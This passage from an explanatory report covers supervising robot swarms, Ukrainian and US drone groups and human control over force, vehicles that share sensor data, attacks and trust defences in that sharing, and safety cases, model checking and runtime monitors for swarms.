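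A swarm that looks odd to its supervisor may be failing, or it may still be settling, in which case a correction will prolong the disorder. The two are hard to tell apart on a display that only plots positions.

Strobel, Dorigo and Fritz (2026) suggest in *How foundation models will revolutionize robot swarms* that language models could let an operator ask a swarm about its state in ordinary language and read the messages its robots exchange. They still consider it an unsolved problem to supervise a swarm without mentally overloading the operator. They also want robots to write their own new control programs during a mission, and accept that no person could check these programs before they ran.

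### Drone groups in Ukraine and the United States

Many of the "swarms" in news reports from Ukraine are large numbers of drones flying separately. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece on a Ukrainian defence news site, reserves the word for drones that exchange information and redistribute tasks as a group. Russia's raids with hundreds of Shahed attack drones do not meet this definition, because each drone generally follows a preset route.

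Ukraine has gone further with coordination, but in much smaller groups. An operator using Styx, a system made by the company Swarmer, sets the mission and target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles among themselves and adjust after losses, without a separate human command for every decision. Militarnyi reports that the groups used in combat have three, eight or at most about twenty-five drones.

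Other Ukrainian units use simpler automation and have a pilot fly the difficult part. *Multi-drone control* (2026), from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, describes a system for carrying cargo to the front. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software plans routes that keep the drones apart. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator switches between them with one click and flies each by hand only in the final minutes. The ministry credits the system with doubling one battalion's deliveries within a month.

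The hand-flown part limits how many drones one person can run. If it takes three minutes per drone, ten drones need half an hour of piloting, and any two that arrive together will have to take turns. Staggered take-offs spread out the arrivals.

A shortage of soldiers is one reason to put one person in charge of several machines. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reported that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group had put a single pilot in charge of a raid by five bomber drones to save manpower. As at Fort Campbell, the whole crew is larger than the number of pilots, since drones still need people to load and maintain them.

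Shield AI announced in June 2026 that its Hivemind software had coordinated two different types of drone in a test in Oklahoma. According to InternetUA's *ШІ вперше керував бойовими дронами у системі рою* (2026), the software changed the drones' courses and reassigned targets between them in flight without human input. This is the company's own account of a trial. Assigning drones to targets is also a smaller step than deciding whether to attack a target at all.

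The US Defense Department's 2023 Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each strike, so an operator who approves a type of target and an area in advance might satisfy it. With Styx, the operator likewise makes part of the decision at the start of the mission, by choosing the area.

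### Whether commanding a group is real control

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control" over weapons. The phrase has no agreed definition, but it usually means that a person should understand the situation well enough, and have enough time, to make a real decision about using force.

Defenders of group-level command can point out that military officers have always worked this way. A company commander chooses an objective and sets limits, but does not aim each soldier's rifle. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams similarly compared the swarm commander to an American football quarterback, who selects a play and makes minor adjustments. The trials give this view some support, because choosing robots one by one was slow and error-prone and distracted supervisors from the mission. In the laboratory, frequent orders broke up the swarm. Insisting on directing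 every machine can therefore reduce a person's control over the outcome.

Critics can answer that soldiers and football players understand what the order is for. A soldier who finds a family in a building marked as an enemy position can hold fire and report back, and can be tried for failing to. A drone will hold fire and report back only if its software recognises the family and its designers planned for the case. The supervisor may not be able to step in either. If a hundred drones each find one target within ten minutes, a person who has to approve every strike has six seconds for each. At Fort Campbell the picture was sometimes five times older than that, and approval becomes a formality when the supervisor has so little time and such old information. Gordon (2026) argues in *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* that people need to act now that armies are using AI-guided drones in real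 wars.

How much control a group-level order gives the supervisor depends on what it leaves the machines to decide. With "Photograph this building", the machines choose which drones to send and which routes to fly, and a bad choice wastes a battery or breaks a drone. With "Attack the vehicles in this area", they also have to judge which vehicles are military and who is standing next to them. Group-level command seems to give real control in the first case. In the second, it does so only if the area is small, the targets are hard to confuse with anything else, and the situation is unlikely to change between the order and the strike. Otherwise a person needs to look at each target, and there have to be few enough drones for that to be possible.

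The OFFSET trials cannot show whether machines could be trusted with the second kind of order, because the enemies in the trials were represented by printed codes designed to be easy for a camera to read. The trials did expose a practical problem with holding commanders responsible. When two supervisors shared the Raytheon team's swarm on the last day, the software did not log which of them gave each order.

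## Vehicles that pool what they see

At Fort Campbell, robots sent their findings to a map that one supervisor watched. Cars that share perception send their findings to each other, and each car's software acts on them without a person in between. For example, a bus may hide an oncoming car from a car waiting to turn left, while a third car across the junction has a clear view of it. If the third car reports the oncoming car by radio, the turning car can wait for it to pass. If a report is wrong, the turning car can also brake for a vehicle that does not exist.

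Researchers call this cooperative or collaborative perception. They have studied it mostly with recorded and simulated traffic, and in a few small road trials.

### Three things a car can send

A car can send its raw sensor data. Most of these experiments use lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points with each sweep. The receiving car merges the clouds and looks for objects in the result. This preserves all the evidence but requires sending a lot of data. For example, a sweep of 100,000 points at 16 bytes each is 1.6 megabytes. *CooperScene* (Wu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial car-to-car radios on three cars and a roadside unit, and its results imply a rate of roughly 0.2 megabytes per second. At that rate, one sweep would take 8 seconds to arrive, and a lidar typically makes ten sweeps a second.

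At the other extreme, each car identifies objects itself and sends a list of their types, positions, sizes and speeds. *From Features to Reference Points* (2025) puts the average at 3 kilobytes per second for about ten objects, updated five times a second. But the list leaves out anything the sender was unsure about. If two cars each detect only a few points on a cyclist, neither may list the cyclist, even though their combined points would have been enough to identify one. *SafeCoop* (2025) adds that the receiver has little chance to correct a sender's mistakes.

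Features are a compromise between the two. A neural network converts the sweep into a grid seen from above, in which each cell holds numbers that summarise what is there. The network learned this code during training, and nobody assigned meanings to the numbers. The receiver combines the grids, and another part of the network detects objects in the result. This process can preserve weak evidence, and the messages can be much smaller than the raw data.

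The usual score for these systems is average precision, given here on a scale from 0 to 100. It rewards finding real objects and penalises reporting false ones. A detection typically counts as correct if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes is at least half of the total area they cover together. The scores below come from *UrbanIng-V2X* (2025), which tested systems on real traffic at a junction they had not seen in training.

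| Cars share | Data needed | Can a person read it? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | – | 18.3 |
| Raw sensor data | Too much for present car radios | Yes, as a picture | 22.8 |
| Features (V2X-ViT, a 2022 design) | From 2 kilobytes to 10 megabytes per message, depending on the design | Only with the right network | 22.5 |
| Object lists | About 3 kilobytes per second | Yes | 11.1 |

Feature sharing generally did best in this test, although one feature-sharing method, V2X-ViT, did slightly worse than sharing raw data. Sharing object lists did worse than sharing nothing, because the software had trouble matching the lists. If two cars place the same van a few metres apart, the merged list may contain two vans. Lists can still work well when the cars know their positions precisely. In a road trial described in *CooperDrive* (2026), cars shared their exact positions and object lists,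 and the process from sensing to planning took 89 milliseconds on average.

### Gains on datasets and over real radios

Feature sharing has improved quickly. On V2X-Real, a dataset recorded with real vehicles and roadside sensors, early published scores were 21.2 without sharing, 29.1 with shared raw data and 35.8 with V2X-ViT, a feature-sharing method. *Dense Coverage, Sparse Refinement* (2026) reports 56.8 with messages of at most 2 kilobytes. The systems used different detectors, so better sharing accounts for only part of the increase.

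Most such scores assume that messages arrive in time. Wu and colleagues also calculated what happens over the radio link they measured. These are their results for one car receiving features from two other cars and the roadside unit:

| Design | Data per update | Delay | Score with unlimited radio | Score with real radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2VNet (2020) | 30 MB | 107 s | 75 | 23 |
| V2X-ViT (2022) | 1.0 MB | 10 s | 74 | 52 |
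| ERMVP | 1.0 MB | 5.2 s | 81 | 56 |
| CoSDH | 0.18 MB | 0.9 s | 73 | 61 |

Single cars scored between 18 and 24 with two common detectors, so V2VNet's gain almost disappeared over the real radio. These low single-car scores also make sharing look especially valuable. With a stronger detector, Wu and colleagues got 56 from one car and 84 from three cars together, a smaller but still large gain.

Even CoSDH's 0.9-second delay matters, because a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 12 metres in that time and the receiver may detect it only at its old position. Yang, Xu and Yang (2026), in *Fresh, Not Full*, found that the delay cut CoSDH's score from 70.3 to 54.4 on their part of the same dataset. They then added a small stream containing only the grid cells that had changed most from what the receiver already held. The stream used 6% as much data as the full messages and raised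 the score to 66.9.

Choosing the cells where the sender was most confident of an object recovered much less of the loss. A sender may be very confident about a parked car, but the receiver's old data already show it in the right place.

### Who can read the messages

An operator can check an object list against video and plot raw lidar data as an image, but a feature message is just a grid of numbers. *Automated Vehicles Should be Connected with Natural Language* (2025) describes the leading feature-sharing methods as largely opaque even to their developers.

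Opaque features can still contain the relevant information. The rank test described earlier checks whether an operator's readings are enough to determine a system's state. Here they may be enough, but the operator needs a neural network to interpret them. *Privacy-Concealing Cooperative Perception for BEV Scene Segmentation* (2026) trains one network to reconstruct camera images from shared features and another to prevent this. The second network protects people's privacy, but it could also stop an investigator from seeing what a car had sent.

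The receiving car can also run its own detector on each message before merging them, which gives a list of the objects the detector finds in that message alone. The list doesn't show how much the message contributed to the merged result, because weak evidence from several cars can add up to a detection that no single message would produce.

Cars could also send each other messages in plain language. *LangCoop* (2025) proposes this partly so that human operators can understand and verify the messages. *LACO* (2026) argues that generating sentences takes too long for real-time driving and loses information. A sentence such as "a van is approaching from the left" is easy to read, but a car deciding whether to turn needs the van's position and speed. Plain language seems better suited to explaining intentions than to replacing sensor data.

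### Invented and erased objects

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) tested what happens when one car in the group sends false data. Digital signatures would not have exposed this car, because it was a legitimate member of the group and a signature proves only who sent a message, not that its contents are true.

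The experiments used 300 simulated scenarios for invented objects and 300 for erased ones. Each scenario lasted ten sweeps and involved three to five cars. The invented or erased object was always within 30 metres of the attacked car. An attack to invent an object succeeded if that car detected anything overlapping the chosen spot, and an attack to erase one succeeded if it detected nothing there.

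| Cars share | Invented object accepted | Real object erased | Check caught inventions | Check caught erasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | 86% | 87% | 84% | 81% |
| Features | 90% | 99% | 83% | 84% |
| Object lists | 99% | Under 1% | 81% | – |

When cars shared object lists, real objects were hard to erase because an object stays on the merged list as long as one honest car reports it. The same rule lets a single dishonest car easily add objects that don't exist.

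The check in the last two columns uses maps of free and occupied space. Each car divides the road around it into areas that are free, occupied or unknown, and shares this map, which takes about 10 kilobytes. The receiver merges the maps, using its own where they conflict, and compares the result with the objects it has detected. A detected car in free space may be an invention, and an occupied patch of road with no detected object may be an erasure. The dishonest car can also send a false map, but it cannot change the honest cars' maps.

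Zhang and colleagues give an overall detection rate of 91.5% in their summary, higher than the 81–84% they report for the individual attacks. The false alarm rate was 2–6%, and about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians, whose small outlines are hard to distinguish from ordinary mapping errors. The check cannot work where no honest car has a view, but honest cars' maps covered 96% of the area within 30 metres of the victim.

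The team also recorded eight scenarios with three real cars at Mcity, a test town at the University of Michigan, and replayed them with Baidu's Apollo driving software. In one, Apollo stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, it merged into the path of a car the attack had hidden, and reported a collision. The check would have raised the alarm 2.1 seconds before that collision. That might be enough for a computer to brake, but it leaves a remote operator almost no time to act.

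### Smaller lies and wrongly blamed cars

Such checks must ignore small differences, because honest cars' maps never line up perfectly. An invented car 4 metres long and 2 metres wide creates a conflict of 8 square metres, while a real car of that size reported half a metre to one side creates a conflict of only 2. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) found that existing defences caught fewer than 13% of such small shifts. In simulated driving, a series of them could make a neighbouring car seem to drift into the victim's lane, and the victim braked needlessly in 75% of those tests. A new defence that examines the objects most relevant to the next driving decision caught 58–84%, with a false-alarm rate of 5%.

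Other defences give each car a trust score based on its record, but a single score for everything it reports can hide a dangerous lie. A car that describes 19 objects correctly and lies about the same one in every message still has a record that is 95% accurate. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a separate score for each suspicious object, with the lowest score limiting how far other cars trust the car that reported it.

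When cars shared object lists, this method identified every car that had added a single fake object and 90% of those that had left out a real one. It wrongly flagged 3–6% of honest cars. An earlier method with pooled scores caught only 11% of the cars that added a fake object, and wrongly flagged 10% of honest cars. Detection was harder with shared features, where the new method caught 49–88% of attacking cars, depending on the attack. The new method also needs time to build up evidence, so it may miss an attack that lasts only one or two sweeps.

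Trust scores can also wrongly penalise an honest car. *Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same team, simulated objects that lidar detects from some directions and misses from others. Every car reported honestly, but the one with the poor view disagreed with the rest. In the worst case, the defence lowered that car's trust score below the acceptable limit in 88% of scenarios, compared with 13% when the object was an ordinary car. Excluding an honest car can make the group miss anything that only that car can see.

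A defence sensitive enough to detect one false object will also detect an honest disagreement, and it cannot easily tell the two apart. ROBOSAC, which compares whole scenes, rarely flagged the honest car in these tests, but in the team's later tests with shared features, it caught fewer than 6% of the cars that sent false data about one to three objects.

As a partial remedy, Liu and colleagues had each car first check its own perception and mark doubtful areas as uncertain. Other cars then ignored those areas when judging whether to trust that car. This reduced wrongful blame by 35–100%. A dishonest car could mark areas as uncertain to protect its trust score, but the others would then ignore its false data there too.

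### Three cars at a junction

Suppose three cars report on one lane of a junction. Cars A and B report that it is clear, and car C reports a motorcycle. Before the reports arrived, the chance of a motorcycle being there was 50%. Each car is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others.

If the lane is clear, A and B are right and C is wrong, and the probability of these reports is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.045. If there is a motorcycle, A and B are wrong and C is right, and the probability is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.0024. The first probability is 19 times the second, so there is a 95% chance that the majority is right and the lane is clear.

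If a parked lorry hides the lane from both A and B, their failure to list a motorcycle carries no information about whether one is there. That leaves only C's report, and the chance of a motorcycle rises from 5% to 95%. Counting votes gives the wrong answer here, but cars can fix this by reporting "unknown" for places they can't see. The method that scores each object separately follows this principle by counting a missing object against a car only if the car declared that it could see the location.

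Shared software is harder to deal with. Suppose A and B both have a clear view but run the same detector and always make the same mistakes. B's report then adds nothing to A's, so the vote is effectively one against one, and the chance of a motorcycle is 50%. An "unknown" mark wouldn't help, because both cars report an empty lane with high confidence. In practice, the detectors' mistakes would probably be only partly correlated, since two cars rarely view an object from the same angle.

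Feature sharing makes this problem more likely. According to *SimBEV2X* (2026), feature sharing normally requires every car to use the same feature extractor, because accuracy drops sharply otherwise. Some newer designs translate between different networks, but Zhang and colleagues note that cars sharing features typically run the same model. Cars that share object lists can use different detectors, which makes their agreement stronger evidence.

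Even a sound vote gives a result that is only probably true. A car should not enter a lane with a 5% chance of a motorcycle in it if it could wait two seconds and check with its own sensors. But if every car stops whenever one car reports an obstacle, a single car that is faulty or deliberately sends false reports can stop the whole group.

### What an operator would need to record

The cars at this junction may each have different information about their surroundings. Each car merges its own sensor data with whatever messages reach it, and a car that sends false data can send different versions to different receivers. The operator therefore needs a record from every car so that an investigator can establish what information each one had before a crash.

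Each record should contain the messages as they arrived, the sender's identity, and the times when the sender captured the data and when the car received the message. Without the arrival time, an investigator could not tell whether a car ignored a warning or received it too late. The record should also contain the positions and headings that the software used to align the data, the car's own sensor data, and the areas the car could not see. It should include the merged result and any trust scores that caused the car to discount a message. If the cars share features, the operator must also keep the exact version of the neural network, since a later version may produce different results from the same numbers.

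The experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that such a record would be enough to rebuild the shared part of a car's picture. Each sender decided which changes to send by keeping a copy of the receiver's data, which it calculated from the messages, their arrival times, the cars' positions and the shared network. The copy matched the receiver's data exactly in all 95,446 comparisons. The experiment used a fixed model of radio delay, so on a real road the receiver would have to log when each message arrived.

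Storing the messages should be manageable because the radio is slow. At 0.2 megabytes per second, a car can receive at most 720 megabytes an hour. The car's own lidar data would take far more space, but the car could keep only the last few minutes of it unless something went wrong.

Crash recorders in ordinary cars were not designed for vehicles that pool what they see. *Enabling Seamless Data Security, Consensus, and Trading in Vehicular Networks* (2024) notes that they did not yet capture messages between vehicles. According to *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), a recorder that runs out of space may also overwrite an earlier event with a new one.

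The receivers' records can show that car C reported a motorcycle, but not why. C's sensor may have failed, its software may have misread a good signal, or someone may have altered the message before C sent it. To determine which happened, an investigator needs C's sensor data and its detector's output as well as the message, just as engineers needed the Cruise car's internal data to explain why it moved again after the crash.

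## Building a safety case for a robot swarm

Engineers write a safety case before deployment to justify letting people near the robots. For a single robot, they can rely on international standards for industrial and service robots. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) points out that these standards do not cover what robots do as a group, and proposes a process for assuring group behaviour.

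The example is a swarm that runs a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The robots collect, store and return jackets in small boxes. No robot has an overview of the room. Each acts on what its own cameras and laser sensors detect, and on messages from robots within 5 metres.

### The six stages of AERoS

Engineers start by describing the robots, the room and the job, and listing hazards such as a blocked escape route. They also trace how one robot's fault could affect the others. For example, a robot with a failed motor might stop in a gap between tables, and the robots behind it might queue across a doorway.

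In the second stage they turn the hazards into requirements for the whole group. Many requirements have separate limits for normal operation and for operation with faults. These are some of the cloakroom's:

| Concern | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Fewer than one impact above 0.5 metres per second in a day without faults, and fewer than two in a day with faults |
| Congestion | Fewer than 10% of the robots stationary outside the delivery area at any time |
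| Guests | Robots stay below 0.25 metres per second within 3 metres of a guest |
| Radio failure | Encounters with people rise by less than 10% when a tenth of the robots lose all communication |
| Supervision | A trained person monitors 5 to 20 robots |

The last figure is far below the hundred robots that one supervisor had at Fort Campbell. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements, and the team checked all but one of them in simulation. They did not check the requirement that people in the room carry devices that send their location to the robots. This omission matters because the speed limit near guests may depend on that requirement.

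In the third stage, the engineers decide what data they need and how they will measure success. For instance, they must repeat every simulation with radio failures, and a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are inside the delivery zone and no robot is touching it. In the fourth stage, they choose rules for the individual robots that should produce the right group behaviour. They can write the rules by hand, borrow them from nature or have a program evolve them.

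The fifth step is verification, and the method depends on the requirement. The effects of a broken wheel are easier to test on a real or simulated robot than to describe in equations. A mathematical model is suited to working out how long robots stand still. Finally, the engineers install the software on the real robots, record where they expect reality to differ from the tests, and try the swarm in a closed area where they can shut down all the robots at once.

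At each stage the engineers also fill in a template that links a claim to the evidence for it, and the six completed templates make up the safety case. If a test fails, they go back to an earlier stage. AERoS organizes the evidence but cannot strengthen it. Abeywickrama and colleagues also left a worked example of all six stages to later work.

### Measuring whether the fire exit is clear

The rule "Do not block the fire exit" is too vague to test. In a follow-up, Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, replaced it with rules for two zones on the floor. The red zone, 85 by 185 centimetres, lies in front of the exit, and no robot may enter it. The amber zone is a 50-centimetre border around the red one, and at most one robot may be in it at a time. A program can then check from the robots' positions alone whether the swarm has broken either rule.

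The 10% limit on stationary robots could not have ensured that the exit stayed clear. In a swarm of 100, nine robots could park in front of the exit without breaching the limit, but in a swarm of five, a single stationary robot would breach it, because one robot is 20% of the swarm.

The team tested five robots in a room 3.7 metres square, in runs of 200 seconds. They ran 1,000 simple simulations, 10 detailed ones and five trials with real robots. The swarm broke the rule at every level of testing. These are the average times per run:

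| Situation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| One robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The failure is unsurprising, because the robots wandered at random and could not recognise the exit. The team suggested marking the exit with a radio beacon and programming the robots to keep away from it. The difference between the columns matters more for a safety case. The detailed simulation ran the same control code as the real robots, but in it several robots were in the amber zone for only a quarter as long.

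The team also built a mathematical model of the swarm, which, like the simulations, predicted that the rule would be broken. However, they had filled in the model with data from those simulations, so any error in the simulations would also affect the model. The five real trials are the only independent check, and even in those the tracking cameras lost sight of the robots for 10–21% of the time.

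### Checking every possible state

A model checker took the mathematical model as input. This kind of program examines every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. If it finds no such state, the rule always holds for the model, which no amount of testing could establish. If it finds one, it returns the steps that lead there. For the cloakroom, it returned a sequence in which a robot entered the red zone after 11 seconds.

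The difficulty is the number of states. If each robot can be in one of 10 states, 20 robots have 10²⁰ joint states. A computer checking a billion of them every second would take about 3,200 years to get through them all.

When the robots are identical, engineers can record how many robots are in each state and ignore which ones they are. The number of ways to divide 20 robots among 10 states is

(20 + 10 − 1)! / (20! × 9!) ≈ 10 million,

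which a computer can check in moments. The cloakroom model used this kind of counting. The disadvantage is that it discards detail. If the 10 states are activities such as "searching" and "carrying", the count does not reveal whether two robots that are searching are about to collide. Adding each robot's position to its state restores that information, but the numbers explode again. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, modelled robots on a grid of only 25 squares. One robot gave 423 states and three gave 177,243, and with seven the computer ran out of time.

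### Proofs for any number of robots

Checking a swarm of 20 robots does not show how a swarm of 21 will behave. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore looked for a cutoff, a group size beyond which adding robots can't change the result of the check. If the cutoff is three, checking groups of up to three robots also covers every larger group.

The method follows a few robots individually. For all the others, it records only which states are occupied by at least one robot, so the model stays finite however many robots there are. If a rule holds in this simplified model, it holds for every group size. If it fails, the simplification may be the cause, and the program then searches for a cutoff.

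They applied the method to the alpha algorithm, a set of rules meant to keep a swarm together. A robot that loses touch with its neighbours turns round, and once it is back in contact it picks a new direction. Every robot was supposed to keep regaining contact, however long the swarm ran. This property held for two robots but failed for three when two set off east and the third went west. The third lost contact, turned round and followed the others at the same speed, so it never caught up. The cutoff was three, so the property also fails for every larger swarm.

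The restrictions are severe. The robots must be simple and identical, they must move on a finite grid, and the model leaves out collision avoidance, which robots in a cloakroom would almost certainly need. Some swarms have no cutoff, and for these the search may never end. Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledged that their conditions cover only a small fraction of possible swarms.

The later paper *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell) extended such proofs to agents that perceive their surroundings through a neural network. It also defined an emergence threshold, the group size at or above which a property always holds. This is useful for jobs that need a minimum number of robots. But all the agents must still follow the same template, and the proofs cover only a fixed number of steps into the future.

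### What thousands of test runs can establish

Simulation avoids these restrictions, because engineers can include any robot and any room they can program, but its results are statistical. If a swarm fails in one run out of 1,000 on average, the chance that n runs all succeed is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. After 3,000 runs without a failure, engineers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one run fails, they need about 4,740 runs in total to make the same claim.

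Real trials rarely come near these numbers. Even if all five cloakroom trials had gone without a failure, they would have shown only that the failure rate was below 45%.

A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 runs may also be worse than it sounds. An eight-hour event contains 144 periods of 200 seconds, so the chance of at least one failure would be 13%. Bringing that chance below 1 in 1,000 would require a failure rate of about 1 in 144,000 runs, and demonstrating that rate would take more than 430,000 runs.

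The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, criticised developers of self-driving cars for treating a low accident rate per simulated mile as near proof of safety, because some miles test a car much harder than others. Similarly, a thousand simulated evenings with calm guests provide little evidence of how the robots will behave when the fire alarm goes off. Engineers can simulate more alarms, but to work out an overall failure rate they must then estimate how common alarms are in real use.

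### Contracts between robots

Engineers can also divide the safety argument into contracts, in which each robot guarantees something as long as its neighbours meet certain conditions. For example, robot A might guarantee to stay at least 20 centimetres from robot B, as long as B never exceeds 0.5 metres per second and reports its position ten times a second. B can move at most 5 centimetres between reports, so A adds 5 centimetres to its safety margin. The engineers then check that each robot guarantees what the other assumes. They no longer need to examine every joint state of the swarm, and they can replace B with any robot that meets the same contract.

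A contract's guarantee no longer holds if its assumptions fail. For example, if one of B's reports goes missing, B may have moved 10 centimetres since the last one A received, which is more than A's margin allows for.

A system can also produce a bad result when every contract holds. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that reach a four-way stop together. Each follows the right-of-way rule and waits for another, so the junction is blocked even though no car has broken its contract or hit anything. To rule this out, the engineers need a separate argument about the group, showing that some car always gets to go.

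### Why Sifakis and Harel want checks during operation

Sifakis and Harel argue that analysis at the design stage can't be enough for systems of this kind. Safety engineers traditionally list each hazard and build in a defence against it. Sifakis and Harel cite a study that lists 176 types of hazard for autonomous vehicles, and hazards can occur in combination. The number of machines and their connections also change during operation. Verification methods that work on a fixed set of components have proven mathematical limits when the number of components can vary, so Sifakis and Harel consider formal verification of such systems' overall behaviour infeasible.

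The proof about the alpha algorithm is a useful exception, but it applies to identical robots on a small grid. A designer who wants a provable swarm can keep its rules simple enough for such a proof. For a swarm working in a cloakroom full of guests, the argument of Sifakis and Harel is hard to dispute.

One recommended approach is to do part of the safety assurance while the system is running. A trusted monitor checks the output of a complex controller that nobody has been able to verify. If the output is about to break an essential rule, the monitor switches control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and switches it back when the danger has passed. The safety case then rests mainly on the monitor and the simple controller, which are small enough to analyse. The monitor must also detect the danger early enough for the simple controller to act. The older version of this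 design, Simplex, predates modern machine learning.

### A monitor tested on eight drones

These ideas are rarely tested outdoors on swarms. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) surveyed 330 swarm research papers and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and 1% used more than three drones. They then tested a collision monitor on eight drones.

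Every half second, each drone calculates a box that contains every position it could reach in the next four seconds, and sends the box to the other drones. If a drone receives a box that overlaps its own, it brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear. If two drones flew straight at each other at 5 metres per second, their boxes would start to overlap when they were about 40 metres apart, four seconds before they would meet.

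To test the monitor, the researchers ordered all the drones to fly to the same point. The monitor detected all 140 of the collisions they tried to cause, an average of 3.2 seconds in advance. By the same calculation as for the simulations, 140 detections without a miss support a failure rate below about 2%. Even this bound is optimistic, because the attempts came from only six swarm deployments and were hardly independent.

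The flights revealed faults that a proof on paper would have missed. The software was supposed to take at most 5 milliseconds per box, but in the first flights it took up to 16 because it began another round of refinement whenever any time was left. The researchers corrected this. A worse problem was that only about 60% of the messages arrived. With a 40% chance of losing each message, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so the researchers recommended choosing the timing so that five messages fit into the available warning time. This calculation assumes that losses are independent, but interference that blocks the radio for two seconds would cause several messages in a row to be lost. Some messages that arrived took up to 2.8 seconds, which used up most of the four-second forecast.

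Braking and hovering works for drones over an empty field. In the cloakroom, a robot that braked in the red zone would block the fire exit, so the response to one hazard would create another. Paused robotaxis caused the same problem in San Francisco. The cloakroom's simple controller would need to move the robot clear of the exit before stopping it, and engineers would have to verify that behaviour too.

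### Clashing controllers in telecom networks

A monitor on each machine may not detect when individually sensible decisions cause problems in combination. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) surveys telecom networks in which several AI controllers share the same equipment. It finds many methods for making better decisions, but no general one for checking during operation that different controllers' decisions are compatible.

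Suppose one controller detects that a radio mast has few users and schedules it to switch off in a minute to save energy. Half a minute later, another controller moves 200 users to that mast because the mast has spare capacity. Each decision was reasonable at the time, but together they cut off 200 people. Current safeguards in open radio networks mostly follow fixed rules, and some reverse a change only after service has got worse. Digital twins, which are simulated copies of a network, can predict the effect of an action, but someone still has to decide whether to allow it.

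Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each decision and checking them until the decision has been carried out. The order to switch off the mast would include the condition "fewer than ten users", and the network would cancel the order when the 200 arrived. This resembles a contract that the network keeps checking, and it has a similar weakness. Somebody has to know which assumptions matter, and a controller based on machine learning may depend on some that nobody has identified. The proposal is an outline and still needs experimental testing.

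### When the robots keep learning

If the robots keep learning after the tests, the 3,000 successful runs come from an earlier version of the swarm. Learning also undermines the mathematical shortcuts, because robots that learn separately are no longer identical. Engineers therefore cannot simply count them, and a cutoff calculated for identical robots no longer applies.

AERoS does not cover learning by individual robots. For that, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest adding AMLAS, the University of York guidance they adapted to create AERoS. AMLAS was written for systems that learn from a prepared set of examples before use, so it fits robots that stop learning before they enter service. An operator can still collect data from robots in service, train a new version in the laboratory and repeat the tests before releasing it. This is slow, but it means the safety case always describes the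 robots in use.

If the robots must learn while they work, the monitor becomes more important. Engineers can let the learning controller change freely as long as the monitor and the simple controller stay fixed. This protects only against problems the monitor can measure. The monitor can stop a robot from entering the red zone, but it may miss a gradual change in the group, such as robots learning to leave the boxes of guests in distant corners until last.

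Others want to update the safety case itself. Belter and Głąbowski describe ENTRUST, a method that repeats parts of the verification while a system runs and revises the safety case with the results. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) draws on a software tool that converts a model checker's output into the claims and evidence of a safety case. Such automation reduces paperwork, but the verification still takes time. If the robots change every hour and the checks take a day, the safety case will always be out of date. The operator then has to slow the learning or restrict the robots to behaviour that the last completed check covered.

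### When another owner's robots join

*Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets developers two objectives for a robot that works among other systems, including manually operated ones. They should identify how the interactions could cause unsafe behaviour, and manage those interactions to prevent it. Both objectives are achievable when one company supplies every system in the venue, but much harder to meet if the venue later hires cleaning robots from another firm.

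In *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems*, Kabir and Papadopoulos examine this situation, in which no owner has authority over the others and nobody can list all the combinations in advance. Contracts written beforehand help only with combinations that somebody foresaw. The paper proposes that each system carry a machine-readable description of what it can do, how it can fail and what it needs from others. When systems meet, their monitoring programs exchange these descriptions and work out whether the combination is safe.

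The paper's example has three factory robots that drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do all three jobs, but only one at a time. If the first robot's drill breaks, the program detects that the current arrangement no longer works but that another would, so the first and third robots swap jobs. If two robots can only tighten, no arrangement works and the program stops production. The program gave the right answer in all six scenarios the paper reports. However, the three robots were the same type and the scenarios were hypothetical, so the example leaves out the hardest part of dealing with a stranger's robot.

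A cleaning robot might announce that it always keeps clear of fire exits, but the cloakroom's software could not confirm this and would have to take the claim on trust. As with the cars that share sensor data, a digital signature would show who sent the claim but not whether it was true. A cautious venue could admit only robots that an independent laboratory had tested, or it could treat every newcomer as an unpredictable obstacle and keep its own robots at a distance. The second option requires no trust but gives up most of the benefit of cooperation.

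### Whether any regulator has accepted such a case

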